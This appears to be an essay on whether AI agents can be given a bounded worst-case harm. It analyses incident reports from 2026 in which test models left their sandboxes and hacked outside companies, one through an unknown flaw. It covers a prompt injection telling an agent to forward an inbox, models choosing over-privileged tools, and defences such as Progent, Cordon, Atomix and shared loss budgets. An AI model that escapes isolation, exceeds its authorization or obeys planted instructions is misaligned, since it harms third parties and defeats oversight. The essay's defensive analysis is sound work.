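| Internal research model | Broke into the systems of an unrelated company | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
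| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic discovered the incident months later |

Mythos 5 needed an account with the repository before it could publish anything, and the account required an email address. It tried to find money for a phone number to register an email address with, failed, and eventually found a free email provider that worked. The testers had given it neither account, so even an accurate list of its permissions at the start of the run would have omitted both.

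The damage seems to have been modest. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first report in July, describes access to several hundred rows of one company's production data as the most serious effect. But the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's explanation changed between the two reports. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, although it still thinks that proper isolation from the internet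 would have prevented all four incidents. The cause matters a great deal for training a better model, but less for a worst-case calculation, because the internet was in the action space however the model reasoned.

Other companies had similar incidents. CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a testing partner's error, which gave its model unintended internet access. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports Google's explanation that the model treated the three websites as within the scope of its test. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly retrieved no information. Irregular, an outside firm, ran the Google test and had also built Anthropic's exercises,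 so a shared supplier can link the failures of rival companies' agents.

Better configuration would not have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. It also recounts an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. A home's main fuse limits the power a charger can draw whatever the charger's software does, but a software barrier limits an agent's actions only if it has no flaw that the agent can find.

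All these models had been told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that their makers normally add. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that one set of its filters would have blocked all three of the incidents it had studied in depth, and that another set, which it uses in its coding product, would have blocked two. Such filters make incidents rarer, but a maximum has to include what happens when they fail.

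Agents in ordinary use have caused losses without bypassing any restrictions. Stein reports that production agents have mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. They could do this because they had tools for irreversible actions, such as changing a database or sending an email. A company that lets a coding agent tidy up a database, for example, has usually also given it the ability to delete all the data. Agents being permitted to do more than anyone had in mind is probably a more common problem than agents bypassing their restrictions.

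### The same call can be harmless or ruinous

A charger running at 7 kW draws 7 kW no matter who owns the car, but the effects of an agent's tool calls vary. Emailing a customer's file to that customer is routine, while emailing it to a competitor is a serious breach. Both calls use the same tool and permission, and may differ by only a few letters in the address.

Such slips are common. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identifies wrong inputs, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer, as the most common way agents fail while carrying out a reasonable plan. It cites an earlier benchmark, ToolEmu, in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9 per cent of the time.

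Agents can't yet be relied on to spot the dangerous version of a call themselves. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested this with 2,787 families of tasks, each containing variants that require different behaviour. No system consistently finished the authorized work while also blocking the covert harm. *AgentBoundary* concludes that agents have to reason about what an action will do, not only about how the request looks.

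A planner wouldn't rely on the agent's judgment anyway, and would take the maximum over every possible input. For the email tool, that means the most damaging message anyone could send from the company's address to any set of recipients. Such a message may well exist, but nobody can calculate how much damage it would do, because that depends on how the recipients act on it. Similarly, Mythos 5's package, which was online for about an hour, would have had almost no effect if nobody had installed it. It reached the security company only because the company's scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. According to Anthropic, the model didn't know the company existed when it published the package.

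### Harms that don't add up

Even if the company knew the worst outcome of each call, it would have trouble adding them up, because lost money, leaked data and outages have no common unit. One way around this is to grade severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades each episode from L0 to L6 by the worst action the agent took, based on whether the action was reversible, how far it reached and how much privilege it used.

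This is more informative than counting successful attacks. In one case it describes, a defence had reduced the measured success rate to zero but still let through an action outside the agent's proper scope. But the levels are ranks, so they can't be added. If fifty agents each leak a few records at L3, a total of L150 is meaningless. Taking the highest grade in the fleet gives L3, the same as for one agent, which ignores the other 49 leaks.

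A planner can still report a separate maximum for each kind of harm, as Mohammadi's vector of charges allows. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* similarly defines expected harm, which includes the blast radius as a factor, for one dimension at a time. This avoids having to measure different harms in a common unit, but it doesn't account for interactions between them.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. Suppose one agent can read 100,000 customer records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can email anyone but can't access the records. Neither can leak any records alone, so the sum of their individual worst cases is zero. But if they share a folder, together they can leak all 100,000. Multiplying the sum by a safety factor wouldn't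 help, because the result would still be zero.

### How many agents are there?

British planners in 2022 had no proper count of charge points, but they could have counted homes. Agents leave fewer traces. Anthropic first searched for runs that had reached the internet by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought this was possible. The search missed a batch that also had access, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million for closer review, which found no further cases as serious as the four.

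The company was searching records of its own tests. A firm whose employees install agents on their laptops would have more trouble counting how many are running, and a regulator would have even more. Stein's figures come from public tool servers because there is no register of the agents that use them.

The number of agents can also change by itself. If an agent can start copies, each copy can do the same, and the population doubles every hour, it grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten hours. This did not happen in Anthropic's four incidents, each of which involved a single model working alone. Computing costs limit this growth. If running an agent costs $1 an hour and the only source of money is the $5,000 card, the copies can run for at most 5,000 agent-hours in total. But this limit fails if an agent finds computing power that someone else is paying for.

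### Can anyone compute what a program will do?

Computer scientists have known for decades that no method can determine, for every program, the largest loss it could cause. Such a method would let an analyst rate an agent by examining what it is about to run, because the company could refuse any program whose possible loss was too large.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

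Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T halts, and does none if T runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore settle whether T halts. No procedure can do that for every T, so the checker can't exist.

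The same argument applies if the harmful act is a $1 million payment. Anyone who could compute the maximum loss for every program could also tell whether that loss reaches $1 million, so no general method can compute the maximum loss either. Rice's original theorem concerns the results programs return, but a program can do harm without returning a result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) therefore proves a version for the sequence of actions a program performs.

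Alfonseca and colleagues were writing about a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human, and had to assume that it could run any program. An office agent with a code interpreter already comes close to that ability. Franco and Gershenson attribute the difficulty to the agent's tools. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, but a model that can write programs and have a computer run them can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Approving each tool in advance doesn't help if one of them is an interpreter, because the agent can run a dangerous program through it without using any unapproved tool.

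### What the theorem leaves possible

The 2021 article got a lot of press coverage, and some reporters took it to mean that safe AI was mathematically impossible. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) stresses that the theorem concerns a procedure that has to be right about every program, whereas engineers only need to be right about the programs they intend to run. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The researchers also argue that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs at all.

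Alfonseca and colleagues had conceded part of this, noting that engineers verify restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling, and that approximate checks are possible if one accepts some rate of error. But they doubt that a superintelligence could work under such restrictions, given the problems people would want it to solve. CSER seems right about what the theorem proves. Computability theory can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about how useful a restricted agent would be.

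Even quite mild restrictions can make checking possible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes that if every program an agent submits is guaranteed to halt within a number of steps that a checker can compute from the program's text, the checker can decide whether the program is harmful by running it. Restricting only the format of the programs, without limiting what they can compute, does not help.

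A cautious checker must reject some harmless programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper was written. Watching the program run can never prove it safe, although it would eventually expose the forbidden action if the conjecture is false. In Pérez-Acle's run, the program had checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without performing the forbidden action.

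However, a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge that program correctly. It needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden, and it can refuse the rest. The Linux operating system does something like this with eBPF programs, small programs that can run inside its core only if a verifier can prove them safe.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises by generating 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those misbehaved within the first few steps. Running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But a program written to defeat a particular test can always delay its unsafe behaviour until the test is over, and Pérez-Acle built such programs. A short test may therefore work well on ordinary code and fail completely when an agent, or an attacker who controls one, has a reason to get past it.

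Rice's theorem doesn't fully explain why agents lack a rating, because it applies to chargers too. A smart charger contains a computer, and no general method can predict what every possible charger program would do. A grid planner doesn't need that prediction, because the hardware limits the charger to 7 kW. The theorem rules out getting an agent's rating by analysing its programs, but an agent could still have a rating if something outside it limited its effects.

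### Isn't everything physical bounded?

One objection is that real agents do have outside limits, because their computing power, bandwidth and money are finite. Turing's and Rice's results concern programs with unlimited time and memory, so strictly speaking they don't apply to any real machine.

This is correct, but it helps less than one might expect. With a time limit, a checker can find out whether a program will misbehave by running it in isolation for the full time. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is never wrong can't do much better in the worst case, because someone can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If programs may run for an hour, some will take about an hour to check. Without a time limit, the number of possible memory states sets the limit on checking time instead. A program with 300 bits of working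 memory, less than 40 bytes, can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states.

The agent itself is no easier to test than its programs. Franco and Gershenson consider a tester who can only ask how an agent would respond in various contexts. If the context holds 100 entries and each entry can take ten values, a tester who must be right about every possible agent needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ questions. Even if the tester can read the agent's full description, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for it.

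A trial run also needs a realistic copy of the world. A sandbox can show that a program will upload a package, but it doesn't contain the strangers who might install it.

The physical limits on an agent hold, and a company can calculate them without analysing any software, but they measure the wrong things. The table applies illustrative limits to the office agent for one day.

| Limit | What it caps | What still fits under it |
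|---|---|---|
| $5,000 card limit | Card spending, at $5,000 | An email that accepts a supplier's $200,000 quote |
| Connection of 100 megabits per second | Data sent, at 1.08 terabytes | About 67 billion passwords of 16 characters |
| 500 emails a day | Messages sent, at 500 | One email with the customer database attached |
| One hour per program | Running time, at one hour | A command that deletes a database in seconds |

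The bandwidth limit is the clearest example of a vacuous bound. It stops the agent from sending more than 1.08 terabytes in a day, but to stop it from leaking a 16-character password, the company would have to cut the limit to less than 16 bytes, which would also stop the agent from sending anything useful.

The card limit is far better. If the issuer refuses every payment that would take the total above $5,000, including fees and subscriptions, the agent can't spend more than $5,000 on the card. This holds even if the agent misreads an invoice, an attacker takes control of it, or it writes a program that nobody can analyse. The company has to know how many cards it has, but not how many agents, because a thousand copies that share one card also share its limit.

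Now suppose the same agent pastes a password into a public web page. The $5,000 card limit doesn't prevent this, because the agent spends nothing on the card. If somebody changes the password within a minute, there may be no loss. If the password opens an account that holds $800,000, a thief might take all of it. If it opens a store of medical records, the main harm is to the patients and isn't financial. The company could work out an upper limit on the harm by listing everything the password opens, including any other accounts where someone has reused it, but that limit would be unrelated to the $5,000.

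The last-resort limit, that a company can't lose more than everything it owns, covers only the company's own losses, even where it holds. The 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package were outside Anthropic, so no limit on Anthropic's spending would have protected them.

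## Can an agent's actions be restricted to a list with known limits?

A company can put a gatekeeper like the card issuer in front of every other tool. Suppose it takes away the office agent's browser, card and code interpreter, and leaves it able to do only three things:

- read the calendar;
- email any of twelve approved colleagues;
- pay approved invoices of up to $500 each.

The model can still produce any text at all, but software outside it decides which requests turn into actions.

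### From request to payment

The inputs a tool accepts matter as much as the choice of tools. If a payment tool took an account number and an amount, the agent could pay anybody, or add a zero by mistake. So the company gives the tool a single typed input (one that must have a stated form), which here is the number of an invoice in the accounts system. A clerk has already entered the invoice's payee and amount, and the agent can't change either.

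One payment then goes as follows:

1. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names the payment tool and invoice 1042. No money has moved yet.
2. Software between the model and its tools checks the form of the request, and rejects it if the number is missing or there is an extra field.
3. The software looks up the rules for the payment tool. It applies any rule that forbids the call before any rule that allows it, and refuses the call if no rule matches.
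4. It looks up the invoice. A manager has approved it, nobody has paid it, and it is for $480, so the call passes.
5. The software makes the payment with a bank credential that the model never sees, marks the invoice as paid and returns a receipt.

If the invoice were for $4,800, the software would refuse at step 4 and return an error explaining why, and the agent could carry on with its other work. The order of the rules, the refusal by default and the explanatory error all come from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), one of several systems that control agents this way.

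The table gives the worst case for a day on which 40 approved invoices are waiting.

| Harm | Maximum | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong payment | $500 | The cap on each invoice |
| All wrong payments | $20,000 | 40 invoices, each payable once |
| Files deleted | 0 | No tool deletes anything |
| Emails sent straight to outsiders | 0 | The list of recipients |
| Calendar entries shown to the wrong colleague | Every entry | The size of the calendar, though the damage has no set value |
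| Harm done by people who act on an email | Unknown | Nothing in the agent's rules |

For payments, the company has recovered everything that a grid planner needs. The possible payments are fixed, each has a largest effect, and dollars add. Copies of the agent would share the same invoices, as they would the card, so the company doesn't have to count them. (Where an action can repeat without running out of invoices, the company needs a running budget as well.)

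### Why not ask the model to be careful?

Security engineers call this least privilege. *SkillScope* (2026) cites NIST's definition, under which users and their programs get only the access their tasks require. It adds that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another.

Without enforcement, current models often use more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks with six tools each, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Every tool could do the job, so no model needed a more powerful one. *FORTIS* (2026) found the same tendency across model families and subject areas, in ordinary use with no attacker. For example, a model asked to deal with several items may choose a tool that reaches all of them at once instead of using a narrower tool several times. Models also switch to a more powerful tool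 when the narrower one lacks an optional feature.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) made the first call to each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error, and counted how often models turned to a riskier tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Labels showing each tool's privilege level made this rarer in every model that did it measurably often, while irrelevant text in the same format did not. The labels take little effort to add and are probably worth adding, but a model can ignore them, so they don't change the worst case.

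### Rules that only tighten

Fixed rules suit an agent with one job, but a general assistant needs different permissions for each task, and these often become clear only partway through. Progent has a language model write the rules at the start of each task and revise them as the agent gets new information.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email requests. The first set of rules permits only a search for that email. The email requests a summary of recent mail, posted to the workplace chat service Slack, so the agent needs more tools. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. It tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, but Progent blocks the attempt because no rule permits the tool for sending email. The agent then posts the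 summary as intended.

An attacker might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore compares each revision with the rules already in force. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that a policy P permits, a revised policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A revised policy needs approval if it permits any call that the old policy would have refused. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the two policies. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this comparison, because the rules are simple conditions on tool names and inputs, not arbitrary programs.

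Removing actions from a set can't raise the largest harm the set allows, so a company that has worked out that maximum for one policy can rely on the figure through every automatic revision. It has to recalculate only when somebody approves an expansion of the policy. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 per cent of revisions needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many of their assigned tasks as before. They measured Progent's effect on completed tasks and approvals, but not on running time.

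The 1.0 per cent mostly measures how well the model wrote the rules, and isn't a test of the guarantee, because the researchers had the software approve every expansion of the policy automatically to imitate a careless user. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Progent also relies on the user's request being honest and on every effect passing through a tool it can check. One version, which sits between an agent and its outside tools, can't check tools built into the agent.

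*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) instead uses rules that each name an event, a condition to check and a response. Before a bank transfer, for instance, a rule can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. The researchers wrote rules for agents that run code, control a household robot or drive a car.

The rules stopped more than 90 per cent of unsafe code runs and every hazardous robot task in the test. With the rules in place, the agent completed 54.26 per cent of safe robot tasks, down from 58.62 per cent. Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run took 25.4 seconds for the coding agent and 9.82 seconds for the robot.

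AgentSpec allows any action that matches no rule. This makes the system easy to add to an existing agent, and the results suggest that it prevents a lot of harm. But it doesn't by itself produce an envelope, because a planner can't put a figure on the actions that no rule covers. Progent blocks any action its rules don't cover, so the rules define a set of actions for which a planner can calculate a worst case.

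### Holding effects back

A code interpreter needs different treatment, because one permitted call can run any program. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs each command on a copy of the agent's files. The command can access the network only if its tool has declared a need for it, and then only listed hosts. When the command finishes, the software lists every file that the command created, changed or deleted, and applies the changes to the real files only after a check.

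This avoids having to predict what a program will do, because Cordon lets the program run and inspects the results while they are still on the copy. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted a large number of files. Cordon counted more deletions than its rules allowed and discarded them all. The method depends on isolation, which failed in several of the 2026 incidents.

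An agent can't try out sending an email on a copy of the world, so the email has to wait. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether they can be undone. If an agent books a trip, Atomix reserves the hotel immediately, because it can cancel later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the confirmation email until the other bookings have succeeded, and in the meantime reports to the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and discards the email.

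In 500 trials, an email should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had relied on outdated information. Without protection, all 500 emails went out. With Atomix, none did, and it still delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid cases. With only 500 trials, the true rate of wrongly sent emails under Atomix could plausibly be as high as 0.74 per cent.

The checks added about 7 microseconds per step, far less than a tool call takes. When each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of failing, agents completed 57 per cent of 30 shopping tasks cleanly with Atomix and none without it. A simpler method, which restores a saved state and tries again, did almost as well at 53 per cent, but it let out 200 of the 500 unwanted messages in the email test.

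Atomix also deals with a weakness in the office agent's $20,000 maximum, which assumes that the agent can pay each invoice only once. Two copies of the agent might look up invoice 1042 at the same moment, both find it unpaid and both pay it, for a total of $960. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a similar clash, in which four agents tried to cancel or change the same orders. Unprotected agents made about five conflicting changes per run, while agents using Atomix made none in 100 runs. Without such protection, the maximum again depends on the number of agents, because each extra copy could pay the same invoice once more.

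### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Atomix controls when an effect becomes final but doesn't check whether the effect is a good idea. In a test with 22 invalid actions, it let all 22 through until the researchers added a separate content check, which stopped them all.

Checking each action separately may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a computer failure. It reads the system's logs, which contain a secret access key, and posts a summary to the team's chat channel. Rules about individual tools would permit every step, because the agent needs to read the logs and the team expects a message. Yet the key may end up in the channel, and a filter that searches outgoing messages for keys might miss it if the agent has reworded or encoded it.

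Cordon records which results the agent derived from which sources, and holds all outside effects until it can check the task as a whole. If a path leads from a secret to a recipient who isn't authorized to see it, the message doesn't go out. The researchers tried this on 45 workflows that each ended in a violation:

| Protection | Stopped in time | Noticed too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
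| Stand-ins for existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

On two standard benchmarks without attacks, Cordon did not measurably change the share of tasks completed (90.0 against 87.5 per cent on one, and 100 per cent in both cases on the other). On the 45 risky workflows, it raised the average time from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds (22.7 per cent) when every risky action waited for approval and received it. When Cordon rejected risky actions instead, the average fell by 7.5 per cent because the runs ended sooner.

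The perfect score deserves some caution because Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves around five kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, and compared it with their own imitations of competing defences. The result is good evidence that tracking a whole task catches what step-by-step checks miss, but weaker evidence about risks that nobody anticipated. Cordon also covers only the tools that pass through it.

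Its unit is a single task, which may be too small for a fleet. If the two agents that could leak customer records through a shared folder had separate tasks, checking each task separately might not reveal the link between the records and the email. A company could forbid the shared folder, but only after noticing the combination.

### Free text has no rated power

The office agent is allowed to email twelve colleagues, including the finance director. Suppose it writes to the director that a supplier has changed its bank details and needs $80,000 today. The recipient is on the list, the email tool has worked correctly, and the agent has paid nothing. If the director believes the message and pays, the company loses $80,000, four times the limit on the agent's own payments.

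The company could extend the calculation to include whatever the twelve recipients can do. If the director can approve payments of up to $2 million a day, the agent's worst case includes that amount. This may still give a true upper limit on financial losses, but probably one too high to be useful. The same applies if a recipient is another AI agent with wider permissions, which may act on the email without the doubts a person might have.

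Typed inputs could close most of this gap too. The email tool might offer five fixed messages, such as "The meeting has moved to" followed by a date and time. An agent could still send someone to the wrong meeting, but it couldn't talk anyone into a payment. It also couldn't answer a question or explain a delay, which is most of what people want from an assistant that writes email. A less drastic option is to leave the text free and require the finance department to confirm payment requests by phone, though the limit then depends on the staff following the procedure.

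Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that work only through text and attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For this reason, they removed two AgentDojo tasks in which planted text steers an agent towards a different but genuine hotel. Progent could hardly have stopped these attacks, since booking a hotel was the agent's job.

### When the list is wrong

The software enforces a limit as written, even if someone entered it incorrectly. If a clerk enters the office agent's cap as $5,000 instead of $500, the maximum for 40 invoices rises from $20,000 to $200,000 without any error message.

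Mohammadi and colleagues measured what such mistakes do in Atomix, which relies on developers to label each tool's effects. When they deliberately mislabelled the email tool so that Atomix no longer held messages back, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. In another test, they listed too few of the records an action touched, and conflicting changes got through in 66 of 200 trials. Listing too many caused no violations, so it is the safer choice when developers are unsure, though it can make agents wait for each other unnecessarily.

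*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on rules that people can easily get wrong. Having a model write the rules saves effort, but models make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write AgentSpec rules from examples. The rules caught 87.26 per cent of risky code, but some protected only the files named in the examples and missed similar ones. Others were too broad. When told to prevent harm from spilled liquids, the model banned all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering a plant.

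These mistakes are at least easier to find than mistakes in a model. The office agent's rules fit on a page, so a second person can read them before the agent starts work. Nobody can check a language model this way, because billions of numbers determine its behavior.

### Do the limits make agents useless?

The good results on AgentDojo may be partly due to easy tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. In the others, a defence can look good by holding the agent to its first plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning, with an average of 33 available tools and about seven steps. Some steps also depend on helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. The table shows their results for agents that use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

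| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL, a 2025 system, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything from outside, and then controls where data can flow. Planted text can't add a step to the program, but the agent can't add one either when it finds something legitimate that the program didn't anticipate. DRIFT also starts from a plan but can revise it. Progent can revise its rules too, but it struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools. Its errors built up over long tasks until the rules blocked almost all useful actions.

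Li and colleagues report that the defences also struggled with models that are newer than GPT-4o and might write better rules, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the completion rate was 25.0 per cent under Progent and 51.7 per cent without a defence. The researchers told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, so the results apply to agents that work unattended.

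Defenders of restriction can reply that many jobs don't need a general agent. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in use or on trial and interviewed 20 teams. They found that 68 per cent of the systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that organizations deliberately give up some capability to keep control. Most of the agents serve a company's own staff or its customers directly, so somebody usually sees the output.

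This evidence supports the reply only partly. Limiting an agent's steps doesn't limit its permissions, and an agent with access to a database can delete it in one step. The participants were also volunteers, many from the researchers' own networks. The data are from 2025, and the shift Stein found towards open-ended tools suggests that builders who were content with narrow agents then may want more from today's models.

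Still, the poor results on *AgentDyn* seem to count mainly against having software guess the permissions for an open-ended task. They have little bearing on the office agent, whose job is the same every day. A person can write its rules once, and it can do its job without browsing the web. Fixed rules would hinder an agent much more if it had to repair unfamiliar software or research a new market, because nobody knows in advance which tools and sites it would need.

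A company could use narrow agents with fixed rules for payments and customer records, and a general agent for open-ended work. The general agent would work in isolation, with no power to pay or send anything, and leave its results for a person to review. The company could then calculate the maximum direct loss from the narrow agents' payments. But if a narrow agent reads a file the general agent wrote, it may act on instructions in that file, so the company also has to control what passes between the agents.

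## Can a running budget cap the losses of a whole fleet?

The office agent's payments had a maximum because only 40 approved invoices were waiting. The fifty purchasing agents have no fixed list of orders. Each may order up to $50,000 at a time and can order again later, so the fleet can far exceed the $250,000 of exposure that the company tolerates, even if every order is checked correctly.

Splitting the company's $250,000 into fifty shares of $5,000 would prevent an agent from placing an urgent $50,000 order, even if the other 49 agents were idle. Mohammadi instead proposes an irreversibility budget, one running total for the whole fleet. Before each action, software outside the agents adds the action's risk to the total and refuses the action if the total would exceed the limit.

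### From an order to a charge

Suppose an agent wants to order $50,000 of parts.

1. The software works out what kind of action this is from the tool and the request that the agent is about to send. It ignores the agent's own description, so an agent can't pass off a final order as a refundable one. If the software doesn't recognize the action, it assumes the most expensive kind that could match.
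2. It looks up the charge, an estimate of the loss that would remain after the company had cancelled, resold or recovered what it could. Mohammadi uses the value-at-risk, which for this order is $26,000, or 52 per cent of its value.
3. It checks three accounts: the agent's, the workflow's (the job that the agent is working on) and the company's. If another $26,000 would take any of them over its budget, the software refuses the order.
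4. Otherwise it reserves $26,000 in all three accounts in a single step, so that two agents can't claim the same room.
5. If the order goes through, the reservation becomes a charge that lasts until the budget renews. If the agent cancels the order, the software releases the amount.

Nine such orders, totaling $234,000, fit within the company's budget. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, so the software rejects it.

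This is not yet a worst-case limit, because the charge is a value-at-risk. If the company recovered nothing from the nine orders, it would lose $450,000. To rule that out, it would have to charge every order at its full $50,000, and only five orders would fit within the budget. The lower charge is a reasonable bet as long as the orders' outcomes are independent. In that case, a loss of $250,000 would be more than six standard deviations above the nine orders' average total loss of $112,500.

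Weighting transactions by type also lets more work through. In a mix of refundable and final transactions, Mohammadi's ledger allowed 1.8 times as much value to be executed as a cap that counted every transaction at full value. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types carried similar risks.

### A simulated price alert

Mohammadi tested the budget on a simulated trading day of 1,000 time steps. In a calm step, each of the fifty agents had a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing a purchase. A price alert raised this to 1 in 20 for 50 steps. That makes about 24 proposals in the calm steps and 125 during the alert. A typical purchase was worth about $15,000, and the company recovered three-quarters of the value on average.

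With only a cap on each order and a rate limit on each agent, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount, or $600,000. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance, though 300 runs can't rule out a true failure rate of up to 1.3 per cent. The average loss with the shared budget was about $120,000, because the ledger charges 52 cents for each dollar ordered and the company loses 25 cents.

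Mohammadi then varied the number of agents while keeping the tolerance at $250,000:

| Agents | Average loss with local checks only | Average loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 (2.4 times tolerance) | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million (9.7 times) | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million (48 times) | About $120,000 |

The middle column follows almost directly from the set-up, since more agents place more orders while the tolerance stays the same. The figure of 48 is therefore not a forecast for real fleets. The last column is more useful because it means the company doesn't have to know how many agents it has. They all draw on one budget, as copies of the office agent would share one card.

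The budget also limits an attacker who splits a large transfer into small pieces, because ten orders of $5,000 use up as much of it as one order of $50,000. Local checks let through all of a $1.5 million transfer split this way, while the ledger let through $459,000 however small the pieces were.

A circuit breaker is a simpler alternative that lets agents act freely and halts them all once losses reach a limit. In Mohammadi's simulation, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when loss data reached the breaker immediately. With a 50-step delay, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as much as with no breaker. The alert also lasted 50 steps, so most of the damage had happened before the breaker could halt the agents. Real losses on supplier orders may take weeks to show up.

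### The cost in refused work

With a budget of $250,000, every routine order before the alert went through, but only 14 per cent of the orders during the alert did. Some of the refused orders were probably good, since the alert had made buying sensible. The budget was then used up, so routine orders after the alert had to wait for it to renew.

A $500,000 budget would admit more orders, but losses then exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in up to a third of the runs. This is expected because 25 cents are lost for every 52 cents charged, so the average loss is about $240,000 when the full budget is used.

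It seems better to keep the budget and let somebody approve exceptions. When Mohammadi allowed an outside authority to approve up to 50 extra actions, 93 per cent of the work after the alert went through, and exposure rose by $75,000. The software records these approvals in a separate account so the company can see which risks it chose to take.

A shared budget also lets one busy workflow use up money the others need. In one test, a runaway workflow cut another's completed work to 48 per cent of normal. Limiting each workflow to 60 per cent of the company's budget raised this to 89 per cent. An attacker could use up the budget on purpose and stop the company's purchasing without stealing anything.

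### Charges are not losses

The company wants its actual losses to stay within the budget. This takes two inequalities:

actual losses ≤ total charges ≤ budget

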